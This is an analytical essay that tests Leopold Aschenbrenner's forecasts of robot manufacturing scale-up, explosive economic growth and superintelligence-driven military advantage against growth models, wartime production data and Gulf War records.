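Production would not reach 100 million in "a few years" at any of these speeds. But Aschenbrenner counts those years from when AI solves robotics, and production will have grown by then. In one scenario, Denain and Rivière suppose that manufacturers make about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Reaching 100 million from that level would take nine doublings, or nine years if output doubled every year and four and a half if it doubled every six months. To get there in three years, output would have to double every four months.

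The delay could end much earlier, though, because Aschenbrenner's argument only requires enough robots to begin building factories. Building and running the plants that could make 10 million humanoids a year would take at most about 160,000 people. If one robot could replace one person, fewer than 200,000 robots could do this work, which is less than a year's output in the same scenario. Far more people make the parts, machine tools and materials, but they could keep working while robots took over construction and assembly.

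"A few years" is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long robots would take to build their first factories, provided they can do the work. Robots would need longer to take over most of the world's physical work, unless production grows much faster than it has in the past. Growth could speed up once robots make more robots, but first they would have to replace the people in the rest of the supply chain.

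### Whether war production, car plants or AI could speed it up

Wartime is the best precedent for very fast growth in manufacturing. Denain and Rivière compared how fast production of various goods grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last column gives the faster rate as a doubling time.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
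| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7 times | 16 months |

In the cases most like robots, the yearly growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. Doubling humanoid output every six months would match the growth of US tank production during the Second World War. The United States fought in that war for less than four years, but manufacturers would have to sustain this growth for more than six to get from the 2025 level to 100 million humanoids a year.

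Denain and Rivière are unsure whether these cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to robots. Robots that could do most manual work would attract far more money than tanks did. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, while civilian robot companies would have to outbid other users for factories and parts.

Car plants are the most obvious factories to convert. Todd compares the two industries by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, while a humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If half of that capacity carried over to robots, the result would be:

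90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks that manufacturers could perhaps reach that number in under five years. Estimates based on floor space are much lower. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, and Denain and Rivière expect about 0.09 humanoids from the same space. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year. The estimates differ tenfold because Todd assumes that a robot needs factory capacity in proportion to its weight. Floor space is probably the better guide at first, since a light robot with dozens of joints can take as much assembly work as a heavy car.

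Converted car plants would also need parts. Making 80 million humanoids a year would take 480 million planetary reducers, or 160 times current production, so the suppliers would have to expand even more than the assembly plants. Todd acknowledges that a particular component could delay production, and that the growth would probably take much longer without car factories.

AI could help with both problems. Todd guesses that with superintelligence, production could expand 2 to 10 times as fast as it has in the past. AI planners could design production lines, find suppliers, train workers and redesign robots to use fewer scarce parts. They could also start this work before the robots were ready, so that factories opened as soon as the software worked.

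The upper end of Todd's range is hard to reconcile with the time it takes to build a factory. At ten times the speed of one doubling a year, output would double every five weeks, but the quickest new factories take six months to build. A commenter on *how quickly could robots scale up*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, goes further and guesses that the world would make a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Even starting from 200,000 a year, output would have to double every month to reach that. This could happen only if existing factories and their suppliers switched to making robots almost at once.

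A more moderate combination could still make it possible to produce 100 million robots a year. If AI-directed workers produced ten times as much, as Forethought estimates, that would equal 3.3 doublings of output. Starting from 200,000 humanoids a year, 5.7 doublings would remain, which would take just under three years at the pace of wartime tank production. This calculation counts some of AI's help twice, because better management would also help sustain that pace. Reaching 100 million a year would also require enough reducers, enough converted factories and robots that customers want to buy, all at the same time.

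## Robot factories and the growth rate

Once robots can build factories, growth depends on how fast machines and robots can reproduce themselves. Aschenbrenner expects growth of 30% a year or more. At the present ratio of output to capital, the US economy could reach 30% only by reinvesting almost everything it produced. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder uses more detailed data on American industry to calculate that a fully automated economy could double about every year. Both figures assume that robots can do all the work, the assumption sceptical economists dispute most.

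### Why factories don't multiply today

Aschenbrenner pictures "self-replicating robot factories quickly covering all of the Nevada desert". In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, he calls this "factorio-world", after a video game about building automated factories. He says nobody can do this already because the number of workers is fixed, so although people can keep adding factories and tools, each new factory adds less output than the one before.

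Economists often describe this with a simple formula:

output = technology × capital^0.3 × labour^0.7

Capital means machines, buildings and other equipment. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, because 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23.

Rough US figures show why growth stops if capital increases but the workforce and technology don't. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, puts US capital at about $70 trillion. The country produced about $28 trillion of goods and services in 2023. With ten times as much capital but the same workers and technology, it would produce only twice as much, about $56 trillion. If Americans still invested a fifth of that, they would spend $11 trillion a year on new capital. But if 5% of capital wears out each year, they would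 need $35 trillion just to replace it. The stock of capital would shrink until investment could keep up with wear.

### What changes when robots supply the labour

Robots are themselves a kind of capital, so factories can make them. If machines and robots double together, output doubles too, however large the economy already is. Each dollar of capital then keeps producing the same amount, and growth follows a simple rule:

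growth rate = share of output reinvested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

With the US figures, a dollar of capital produces about 40 cents of output a year:

0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.03, or 3% a year

If people went on consuming four-fifths of what the economy produced, robots that replaced every worker would at first leave growth close to its ordinary rate. But extra investment would no longer run into diminishing returns, so investors would have a reason to build much more.

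| Share of output reinvested | Growth at 40 cents of output per dollar of capital | Output per dollar needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% a year | $1.75 |
| 50% | 15% a year | $0.70 |
| 87.5% | 30% a year | $0.40 |
| 100% | 35% a year | $0.35 |

The robots themselves would add little to the cost. At $30,000 each, one robot for each of America's 165 million workers would cost about $5 trillion, or 7% of the existing capital stock.

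Because artificial workers could be so cheap, the economy might also use far more of them per machine. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing power and electricity for an AI equal to one worker would cost about $15,000, while each American worker now uses more than $400,000 of capital. In their model, output per dollar of capital rises so much that growth passes 30% a year with only a fifth of output reinvested. That result leaves out robot bodies and depreciation. They say an extreme depreciation rate of 30% would double the required share to two-fifths. If matching a human brain takes ten times as much computing power as they assume, they think explosive growth is unlikely at 2023 prices.

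In the model, cheap workers can also make up for scarce machines quite easily. Extra workers can run a factory at night, but once it runs around the clock, more workers may add little output.

### Three growth rates in one essay

Aschenbrenner gives more than one figure for growth. In his chapter on superintelligence he writes of "30%/year and beyond" and, in the same sentence, of "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the later chapter on China, he says only that growth could reach "the 10s of percent a year".

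The table converts these rates into doubling times. The last column shows how long it would take to fill Nevada with factories, starting from one, if each factory covers half a square kilometre and the number of factories grows at the same rate as the economy. Nevada covers about 286,000 square kilometres, so filling it would take 19 doublings.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Growth over ten years | Time for one factory to fill Nevada |
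|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year, typical today | 35 years | 1.2 times | About 670 years |
| Tens of percent a year (20% to 90%) | 3.8 to 1.1 years | 6 to 610 times | 73 to 21 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 14 times | 50 years |
| Two doublings a year (300%) | 6 months | 1 million times | Just under 10 years |

Growth of 30% a year would be about twice as fast as the best single years of China's boom, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at around 15%. Two doublings a year would make the economy a million times larger within a decade. Only at the faster rate would factories come close to covering Nevada "quickly", although the first factories could multiply faster than the economy as a whole by buying parts from existing suppliers.

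Aschenbrenner says that such growth "follows fairly straightforwardly from economists' models". This is true of the lower rates if robots can do all the work. "Multiple doublings a year" also requires much better technology, so that each dollar of capital produces far more. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how that could happen. AI workers would do research as well as production, so a larger economy would have more researchers and find better methods, which would make it grow faster. They calculate that growth would keep accelerating even though ideas get harder to find, as long as doubling all physical inputs raised output by at least about 60%.

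### Hanson's growth modes

Aschenbrenner also appeals to history with a table of growth eras from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which gives each era its own steady growth rate. The economic historian Brad De Long had estimated world output from population figures, since people lived near subsistence for most of history. Hanson replaced De Long's earliest population figures with newer ones, then looked for a few growth curves that would add up to the two-million-year record. An era "began to dominate" when its curve became the largest part of the total.

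Hanson fitted the data in two ways. Aschenbrenner's table uses the first, but Hanson preferred the second, which lets one era blend gradually into the next.

| Era | Doubling time in Aschenbrenner's table | Doubling time in Hanson's preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting, from 2,000,000 BC | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming, from about 4700 BC | 860 years | 909 years |
| Science and commerce, from 1730 | 58 years | Not a separate era |
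| Industry | 15 years, from 1903 | 6.3 years, from 2020 |

In a May 2000 revision, Hanson labelled the 58-year era with question marks because he found it hard to interpret. It seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry. The number of eras therefore depends on the formula, and the two formulas fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%.

To forecast the next era, Hanson assumed that the next jump in growth would be as large as one of the earlier ones. He also counted the slow growth of animal brains as an era before hunting. The version in Aschenbrenner's table gives four possible doubling times, from about 18 days to four years, while the preferred version gives one to two and a half weeks. The preferred version's three possible starting dates are even less helpful, because two of them, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when Hanson revised the paper.

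Hanson also tested both versions by fitting them to data from before 1900 and using them to predict the growth of world output in the 20th century. Output grew 37-fold. The version Aschenbrenner uses predicted 35-fold growth, while Hanson's preferred version predicted 22-fold.

The preferred version predicted that growth would be speeding up around 2020 towards a doubling every six years, but the world economy now takes more than 20 years to double. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the past half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend. Hanson acknowledges in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* that the early data are poor. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher who had built a mathematical model of long-run growth doubted that, with such bad data, fancy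 mathematics gave more insight than informal argument.

Two or three past jumps show that the growth rate isn't fixed at a few percent a year, but they can't show when the next jump will come or how large it will be. The abstract of Hanson's paper says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster era within a century, so the argument that robot factories would speed up growth has to rest on how they would work.

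### Binder's calculation

Binder examines that mechanism industry by industry. He uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. A steelmaker, for example, buys ore, coal and electricity, and needs furnaces and buildings that slowly wear out. Binder replaces the workers in each industry with robots and computers, which other industries have to make. He then finds the mix of industries in which all grow at the same rate and each produces just what the others need. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest such rate.

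In *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* (2026), Binder gives a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories run for the hours they could manage in a national emergency, and nine months if they run nonstop. For both figures, Binder assumes that all output is reinvested and allows for construction delays and costlier mining, but not for any new technology beyond the robots and AI themselves. The simple US example doubles every 2.3 years at best.

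| | Simple example | Binder |
|---|---|---|
| Capital counted | $70 trillion, including houses | About $34 trillion, mainly business equipment, buildings and infrastructure |
| Factory hours | As today | Much longer, up to 168 hours a week |
| What the economy makes | The same mix as today | Mostly machinery, metals, energy and buildings |
| Fastest doubling time | 2.3 years | 9 months to 1.2 years |

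Houses and restaurants don't help to make more machines, so an economy devoted to growth could stop building them. It could also get more from its existing machines by running them at night. Binder's estimate is therefore higher mainly because he describes an economy very different from today's, in which robots do industrial work and little output is left for people.

Binder finds that if people consumed half of the output, the economy would double every 20 months. That is growth of about 52% a year, still faster than Aschenbrenner's 30%. This is probably the more useful figure, since people would not want an economy that made only machines.

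The result doesn't depend heavily on cheap robots. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and, by working around the clock, replaces about four workers. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories keep today's hours, the economy still doubles in just over two years. Data from 18 rich countries give broadly similar results. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, Binder replaces his average construction delays with separate ones for each industry, and the growth rate hardly changes.

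The economy would take time to reach this speed, because it has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity production would double in about four years and again in another two. Doubling in four years is equivalent to growing 19% a year, so the "10s of percent" in Aschenbrenner's chapter on China could describe the early years, and his higher rates could describe a later stage.

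Binder's method improves on the simple formula by counting actual machines and materials. Its weakness is that each industry in the tables is an average of many products. A commenter on the first part of the series argued that the most advanced computer chips could be the main obstacle, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder doubts this, since chips are a small share of the capital required, but concedes that his tables could hide such a shortage inside a larger industry. They could also hide a shortage of the high-precision gearboxes that limit humanoid production.

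### Tasks that people still have to do

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, which they define as growth above 30% a year, and judged each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. They still thought explosive growth this century was only about as likely as not if AI could do nearly all work. Objections that are unlikely individually can add up to substantial doubt. For example, if nine independent objections each had an 8% chance of holding, the chance that none held would be slightly less than even. Erdil and Besiroglu were also wary of applying growth models to conditions no economy has experienced.

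Economists most often object that some tasks will remain unautomated and hold back everything else. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these tasks "weak links". For example, computers can do matrix calculations very quickly, but a person still has to decide which calculation to do.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model this process and match it to US history since 1950. They find that automation drove most past growth because it moved tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. In their simulation of the future, growth accelerates and eventually reaches at least 5% a year, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The first 75 years look almost the same whether machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite, or people keep a few tasks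 forever.

Binder replies that workers whose tasks are automated can move to the remaining ones. If people are still needed for one task in 20, and everyone moves to those tasks, output can grow 20-fold before the economy runs short of workers. This is the strictest case, in which extra output from machines can't make up for any shortage of human work. Erdil and Besiroglu use a formula in which it can partly do so. The table applies both approaches and assumes that AI makes automated tasks practically free.

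| Share of tasks people still do | Possible increase in output, no flexibility | With moderate flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 400 times |

Output can therefore increase hugely despite weak links, and the disagreement is largely about how long that would take. A 20-fold increase means growth of 30% a year if it is spread over 11 years, but only 4% if it is spread over 75. Jones and Tonetti get slow growth because they expect automation to spread gradually, much as it has since 1950. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to automate most of the remaining tasks within a few years.

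The history behind Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing like an automated AI researcher, so it can't rule out Aschenbrenner's view. Their numbers are also preliminary. They used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks industries had automated in the past, and they warn that better estimates could change the results. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches only 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones considers. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because of faster automation.

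Economists' estimates are low because they take bottlenecks more seriously, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026). This is a better explanation than the one in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that most economists don't expect AGI and consider only recent models such as GPT-4. That doesn't explain the position of Jones, who readily accepts that AI will keep improving very quickly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

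Many weak links in the wider economy wouldn't slow down a robot factory. Steel production doesn't need hairdressers, so total economic output could grow modestly while machine production exploded. Weak links inside factories matter much more. On the South Korean motor line, for example, a person still had to bring the parts. If such jobs remained in every plant, the number of workers would limit the number of factories, though that limit would be much higher than it is today.

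### Scarce materials and energy

Robots can't manufacture land or ore. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much energy from the Sun as people now use, so energy use could double ten times. Cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5% of habitable land, so their area could double six times. These limits would allow many years of growth at 30% a year, but at two doublings a year, the economy would run out of land in three years and energy in five, unless it became much more efficient in using them.

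Ore gets worse as miners use up the best deposits. Copper ore now contains about 0.5% copper. Binder estimates that this share would fall to about 0.15% in an economy ten times as large, and that mines would then need more than three times as much equipment for each tonne of metal. But mining makes up only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

Oil is a more serious problem. Building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Binder calculates that switching to solar and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. O'Neill and colleagues fear that explosive growth would be catastrophic for the environment in any case, because people usually respond to more efficient production by producing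 more. Their argument is mainly a reason to restrain such growth, since environmental damage might not stop the growth in time.

### Who would want the output

A reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. People would certainly want more than they have now. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, which would take less than six years at one doubling every 20 months.

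Consumers who already had everything they wanted would have little reason to pay for growth beyond that point, so it would need other buyers. Other readers suggested arms races and grand projects to remake the world, and Binder expects competing countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to avoid falling behind. These motives are plausible, but they make continued explosive growth a political choice.

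Some people will also prefer human teachers, therapists or chess players to artificial ones. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because it could do so only if such services made up a large part of what people value. Even if total economic output grew slowly for this reason, the production of robots or weapons might still grow quickly.

### Regulation and military competition

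Aschenbrenner concedes that regulation and public resistance could slow this down. But he expects an industrial explosion wherever people remove these barriers, and military competition might force governments to remove them for weapons production.

Erdil and Besiroglu also doubt that regulation could hold for decades. They think AI is more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite international agreements, than nuclear power, which governments have restricted more successfully. Britain had similar trouble from the 1780s to the 1840s, when it tried to keep its industrial lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Binder similarly argues that if one American state bans the robots, a neighbouring state will take the factories and the profits.

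These arguments are stronger against a permanent ban than against delay. Smugglers can move a blueprint or a spinning machine, but a robot industry needs power stations, mines and large sites that authorities can easily find. Local opposition could therefore delay much of the construction, even in a country whose government wanted it.

Military competition would give governments a strong reason to overrule that opposition, but exempting only weapons factories would not be enough, because they would need steel, chips, electricity and machine tools from civilian industry. A government that wanted weapons production to double every year or two would have to let robots into most of its heavy industry, where public resistance to them would probably be strongest.

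## Military advantage from technology and mass production

Aschenbrenner describes three ways superintelligence could give a country a decisive military advantage: hacking, much better weapons, and mass production by robots. Only mass production depends on robot factories. His main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, which shows what better weapons can do to an army that makes serious mistakes. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and his claim that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent is much harder to support, because even a nearly perfect attack could leave a rival able to destroy cities.

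### Hacking, better weapons and mass production

For Aschenbrenner, a decisive advantage is the ability to destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". *Situational Awareness* argues that a country can fall behind in one technology, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, and make up for it elsewhere. He thinks superintelligence is different because it would improve every kind of weapon at once.

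| Source of the advantage | What Aschenbrenner expects | Lead required | Does it need robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | The first superintelligent systems shut down a rival's forces | Perhaps months | No |
| Better weapons | Military research advances by decades in a few years | One to three years | Not for design, but robots would help with testing and production |
| Mass production | Robot factories make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones | Long enough for the factories to multiply | Yes |

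Aschenbrenner is most tentative about hacking, saying only that it could "perhaps" be enough. He adds two other threats that an early superintelligence might make possible: biological weapons and small swarms of drones that could kill a rival's leaders. Both have to be physically made, but ordinary factories or hired people could make them on a small scale.

The superintelligence chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* refers to hacking any "undefended" military system. A rival that took the threat seriously would try to defend its systems. It could use its own, weaker AI to find and fix flaws in them, and keep important equipment off outside networks. Its soldiers could also still fire rifles and simple artillery, which don't need computers.

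Modern armed forces rely on software for radar, communications and supplies. An attacker who used hacking to disable a country's air defences for a few hours could do enormous damage with ordinary bombs. Hacking therefore seems more likely to decide the opening of a war than to win one alone, because the attacker would still need conventional forces ready to strike before the defender recovered.

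Aschenbrenner also compares superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the 16th century, such as Hernán Cortés, who defeated the Aztec empire of several million people with about 500 Spaniards. He credits their technology and strategic and diplomatic cunning. But Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large share of the defenders. The comparison suggests that a superintelligence without robots would need many people to act for it, so skill at persuasion could matter as much as skill at hacking.

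### How a short lead could be worth decades

Aschenbrenner expects military technology, like the rest of science, to advance at least ten times as fast as before. A lead of two or three years would then be worth two or three decades:

2 to 3 years × 10 = 20 to 30 years of progress at the old pace

That is the lead he thinks the United States had over Iraq in 1991, which explains why he says a lead of "a year or two or three" could be just as decisive. The result depends heavily on the speed-up. If military research went only three times as fast, the same lead would amount to six to nine years of progress, and the rival would have made two or three years of progress in the same period.

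Like robotics, weapons research depends on physical tests, so it could speed up less than AI research. Armies also need time to put new designs into use. Aschenbrenner imagines going from horses and trenches to tank armies in a couple of years, then to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later. At that pace, factories would barely have started making one generation of weapons before the next made it obsolete, and crews would have to keep retraining. Robots could help with both problems, so a long lead in weapons would depend partly on the same factories that mass production needs.

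For some weapons, however, a small number would be enough. A new sensor that could find submarines, or software that improved existing missiles, might change the military balance without large-scale production.

### The Gulf War figures

Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, as evidence for the value of a technological lead. He notes that Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the US Department of Defense's *The Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* gives the same ranking. The coalition had guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

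Aschenbrenner cites no source for the lead of 20 to 30 years, and a single number is hard to justify because the age of the equipment varied widely within each side. The US Marines fought mainly with tanks from the 1960s. Iraq's best tank, the Soviet T-72, dated from the early 1970s, only about a dozen years before the newest American model.

His other figures are easier to check.

| Aschenbrenner's claim | What the record shows |
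|---|---|
| The ground war took 100 hours | Correct, but more than five weeks of bombing came first |
| 292 coalition soldiers died | Too low, since 299 Americans alone died |
| The coalition lost 31 tanks | In line with the usual count, which includes disabled tanks |
| Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks | Correct, but more than half were probably lost before the ground war |
| The coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers | Wrong for the war zone as a whole, though some battles were even |
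| Iraq had plenty of time to prepare its defences | It had the time but prepared them badly |

The figure of 292 seems to be an American total that Aschenbrenner applied to the whole coalition. The Congressional Research Service's *American War and Military Operations Casualties* (2019) lists 299 American deaths in Operation Desert Storm, the combat phase of the war, 148 of them from hostile action. The total is 383 with the preceding build-up included. Britain lost another 47 people, and other allies lost several dozen. The coalition's total is probably between 350 and 400, which is still very low for a force of 795,000.

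The remaining corrections come mostly from the defence analyst Stephen Biddle. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, reports that about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, which had destroyed about 48% of the total. Iraq must therefore have started with roughly 3,850 tanks in the area and lost about 1,850 of them from the air:

2,000 ÷ (1 − 0.48) ≈ 3,850

The coalition could bomb on that scale because it controlled the skies, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that technology mattered. But the bombing had destroyed much of the Iraqi army's equipment before the 100-hour ground war began, which makes the quick victory less surprising.

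### Biddle's argument about Iraqi mistakes

Biddle agrees that the coalition's losses were extraordinarily low. He counts 240 attackers killed out of 795,000 (the higher total above includes accidents), which is fewer than one in 3,000 and less than a tenth of Israel's rate in its rapid victory of 1967. He argues that technology alone can't explain this. The Marines lost fewer of their older tanks than the US Army lost of its advanced M1A1s, even though some of the Iraqi units the Marines faced fought back. In exercises in the California desert, American units with M1A1s almost always lost to a highly skilled American team that played an enemy with T-72s.

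His explanation is that advanced technology made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging than they would have been in earlier wars. Iraq's elite Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles showed American gunners where to aim and didn't stop their shells. Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. After weeks of bombing, many crews were staying away from their tanks because they knew tanks were targets, and some mistook the first shells of the ground attack for another air raid.

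Biddle tested the idea with a detailed computer simulation of one battle, 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, a few American cavalry units destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles there and lost one to Iraqi fire. Analysts could rerun the battle in the simulation with one or two conditions changed. The conditions tested were two Iraqi mistakes (poor positions and lack of warning) and two American technologies (control of the air and thermal sights, which detect heat and so work through darkness and sand).

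| Conditions in the simulation | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 2 |
| Iraqis have good positions but no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis have warning but poor positions | About 2 |
| Iraqis have good positions and warning | Almost 50 |
| No US thermal sights, Iraqis make both mistakes | 16 |
| No US thermal sights, Iraqis have warning but poor positions | 39 |
| No US thermal sights or control of the air, Iraqis make both mistakes | 40 |
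| US units arrive spread out, Iraqis make both mistakes | More than 25 |

With both mistakes corrected, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles, although their technology was unchanged. Thermal sights were little help against tanks below ground level because the Americans could see those tanks only at short range, where the Iraqis could also see the Americans.

These results come from a simulation of one battle, and the improved Iraqi army in it was unrealistically good, fighting at a standard few armies could meet. Biddle (1997) explains in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, a later defence of his work, that apart from the two mistakes, the simulated Iraqis fought as well as American troops.

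Daryl Press disagreed with Biddle, arguing that the coalition's skill and its technology were each enough to produce a one-sided victory. He cited the battle of Wadi al-Batin, where he thought the M1A1's armour made it almost invulnerable whatever the Iraqis did. Biddle replied that at least 76 T-72s in that battle had scored no more than 11 hits, which is weak evidence of how the tank would fare against skilled opponents. The Iraqis still knocked out four M1A1s, all by hitting them from the side or rear.

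Biddle and Press were partly answering different questions. Press was explaining why the coalition won so easily, and Biddle was explaining why it lost so few people. Biddle's question is closer to Aschenbrenner's claim, because Aschenbrenner defines a decisive advantage by low casualties as well as victory. A technological lead might defeat a competent army, but the Gulf War is poor evidence that the winning side would lose few people.

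### What the Gulf War implies for superintelligence

Biddle's findings support Aschenbrenner's argument in one respect. In the simulation, a single mistake was enough to ruin the defence, and Biddle concludes that better attacking technology leaves defenders less room for mistakes, which every human army makes. A superintelligence could also improve the attacker's planning and training, so the leader might gain the skill that Biddle considers essential as well as the weapons.

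The war also shows the risk of relying too much on past experience. Many leading experts predicted the coalition's losses beforehand, but the best published estimate was about three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Today's military experts could likewise underestimate what a new generation of weapons would do.

A major power one to three years behind in AI would be a very different opponent from Iraq. It could use its own AI systems to find its mistakes. Much of what Iraq got wrong was also easy to fix without superintelligence, for example by digging in tanks and posting lookouts with radios.

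The coalition also had a limited aim, to drive an army out of a small country, and it fought mostly in open desert. Biddle doubts that the terrain made the war unrepeatable, but Aschenbrenner applies the comparison to the complete defeat of a great power. He also thinks the technological gap could eventually be much wider than in 1991, like that between a modern army and 19th-century soldiers with horses and bayonets. Biddle's simulation removed only a few recent technologies, so it can't test a gap of that size.

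### Drones by the billion

Better weapons and mass production are separate advantages, and the Gulf War is evidence only for the first. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to give the leader enough military equipment and munitions to win by quantity as well. His examples are "millions of missile interceptors" and "billions of drones".

A billion drones is the easier target. From the 16 million drones made in 2025, output would have to grow about 62-fold to reach a billion a year:

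log₂(1,000,000,000 ÷ 16,000,000) ≈ 6 doublings

Six doublings of output would take about 16 years at the recent pace of one every 2.7 years, or six years if output doubled every year. Humanoid robots need more than twice as many doublings to reach 100 million a year.

A government that wanted a billion cheap drones badly enough could probably get them from existing industries, without relying on robots. Factories with human workers already make more than a billion smartphones a year, and a small drone needs many of the same kinds of parts, including a battery, a camera and a few chips. This capacity makes Aschenbrenner's figure more plausible but weakens his argument, because a rival with a large electronics industry could also build that many drones without superintelligence. Larger drones with long range and heavy explosives would be much harder to make in such numbers.

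The war in Ukraine shows both the value and the limits of large numbers of drones. By 2025, Ukraine and Russia were each making small drones by the million, and the drones made it extremely dangerous for soldiers and vehicles to move near the front, but neither side had won the war with them. Each side quickly copied the methods that worked for the other. Both jammed the radio signals that controlled enemy drones, then began steering some of their own through long fibre-optic cables, which jammers can't affect.

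The war in Ukraine doesn't disprove Aschenbrenner's claim, because both sides had large numbers of drones and he expects one side to have far more. It does suggest that the leader would need to stay ahead in design as well as quantity. Even a million drones are little use once a rival has learned to jam them, and a factory that makes only one design could go on producing them for months. Factories run by AI and general-purpose robots might have an advantage if they could change designs faster than ordinary factories.

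### Interceptors by the thousand for every missile

Aschenbrenner makes a more specific claim about missile defence. If there is an industrial explosion, he writes, robot factories could make "thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile". Even at 1,000 for each, this is a very large number. Russia has roughly 500 long-range nuclear missiles on land and in submarines, and the United States made roughly 600 of its most advanced Patriot interceptors in 2025. With those round figures:

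500 missiles × 1,000 = 500,000 interceptors

500,000 ÷ 600 a year ≈ 830 years of production

log₂(830) ≈ 9.7 doublings

After 9.7 doublings, factories would be making 500,000 interceptors a year. The total made would reach 500,000 a little sooner, because it includes the output of earlier years. If output doubled every year, the total would reach that number in about nine years. The table compares this with the time needed to reach a billion drones a year, using growth rates from peacetime and past wars.

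| Pace of growth | Doubling time | A billion drones a year | 500,000 interceptors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent drone production | 2.7 years | 16 years | 21 years |
| US and EU artillery shells during the war in Ukraine | 16 months | 8 years | 12 years |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 6 years | 9 years |
| US tanks in the Second World War | 6 months | 3 years | 5 years |

Building the interceptors would take five years even at the pace of American wartime tank production, longer than the lead of one to three years that Aschenbrenner considers decisive. Interceptors are also harder to make than tank hulls or artillery shells, because each needs a rocket motor and a precise guidance system.

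The calculation also understates the difficulty, because Patriot interceptors are designed for aircraft and shorter-range missiles. The United States has only 44 ground-based interceptors designed to protect the country from intercontinental missiles. Going from 44 to 500,000 would take 13.5 doublings, and the interceptors would also have to be able to stop the missiles.

### Why quantity may not be enough

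It isn't obvious why anyone would need 1,000 interceptors for each missile. Suppose that each interceptor has a 50% chance of success and that the chances are independent. The defender wants to be 99% sure of stopping all 500 missiles:

500 × 0.5ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ 15.6

Sixteen interceptors for each missile, or 8,000 in total, would be enough. If output started at 600 a year and doubled every year, building them would take less than four years.

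The number of interceptors needed rises quickly if the missiles carry decoys. A long-range missile can release several warheads and many decoys, and the two may look alike in space. If each missile released 10 warheads and 50 decoys, and the defender had to shoot at all of them, it would need more than 1,100 interceptors for each missile. Aschenbrenner's figure is far too high for missiles without decoys but reasonable for missiles with many. Sensors that could distinguish warheads from decoys would help the defender more than almost any increase in interceptor production.

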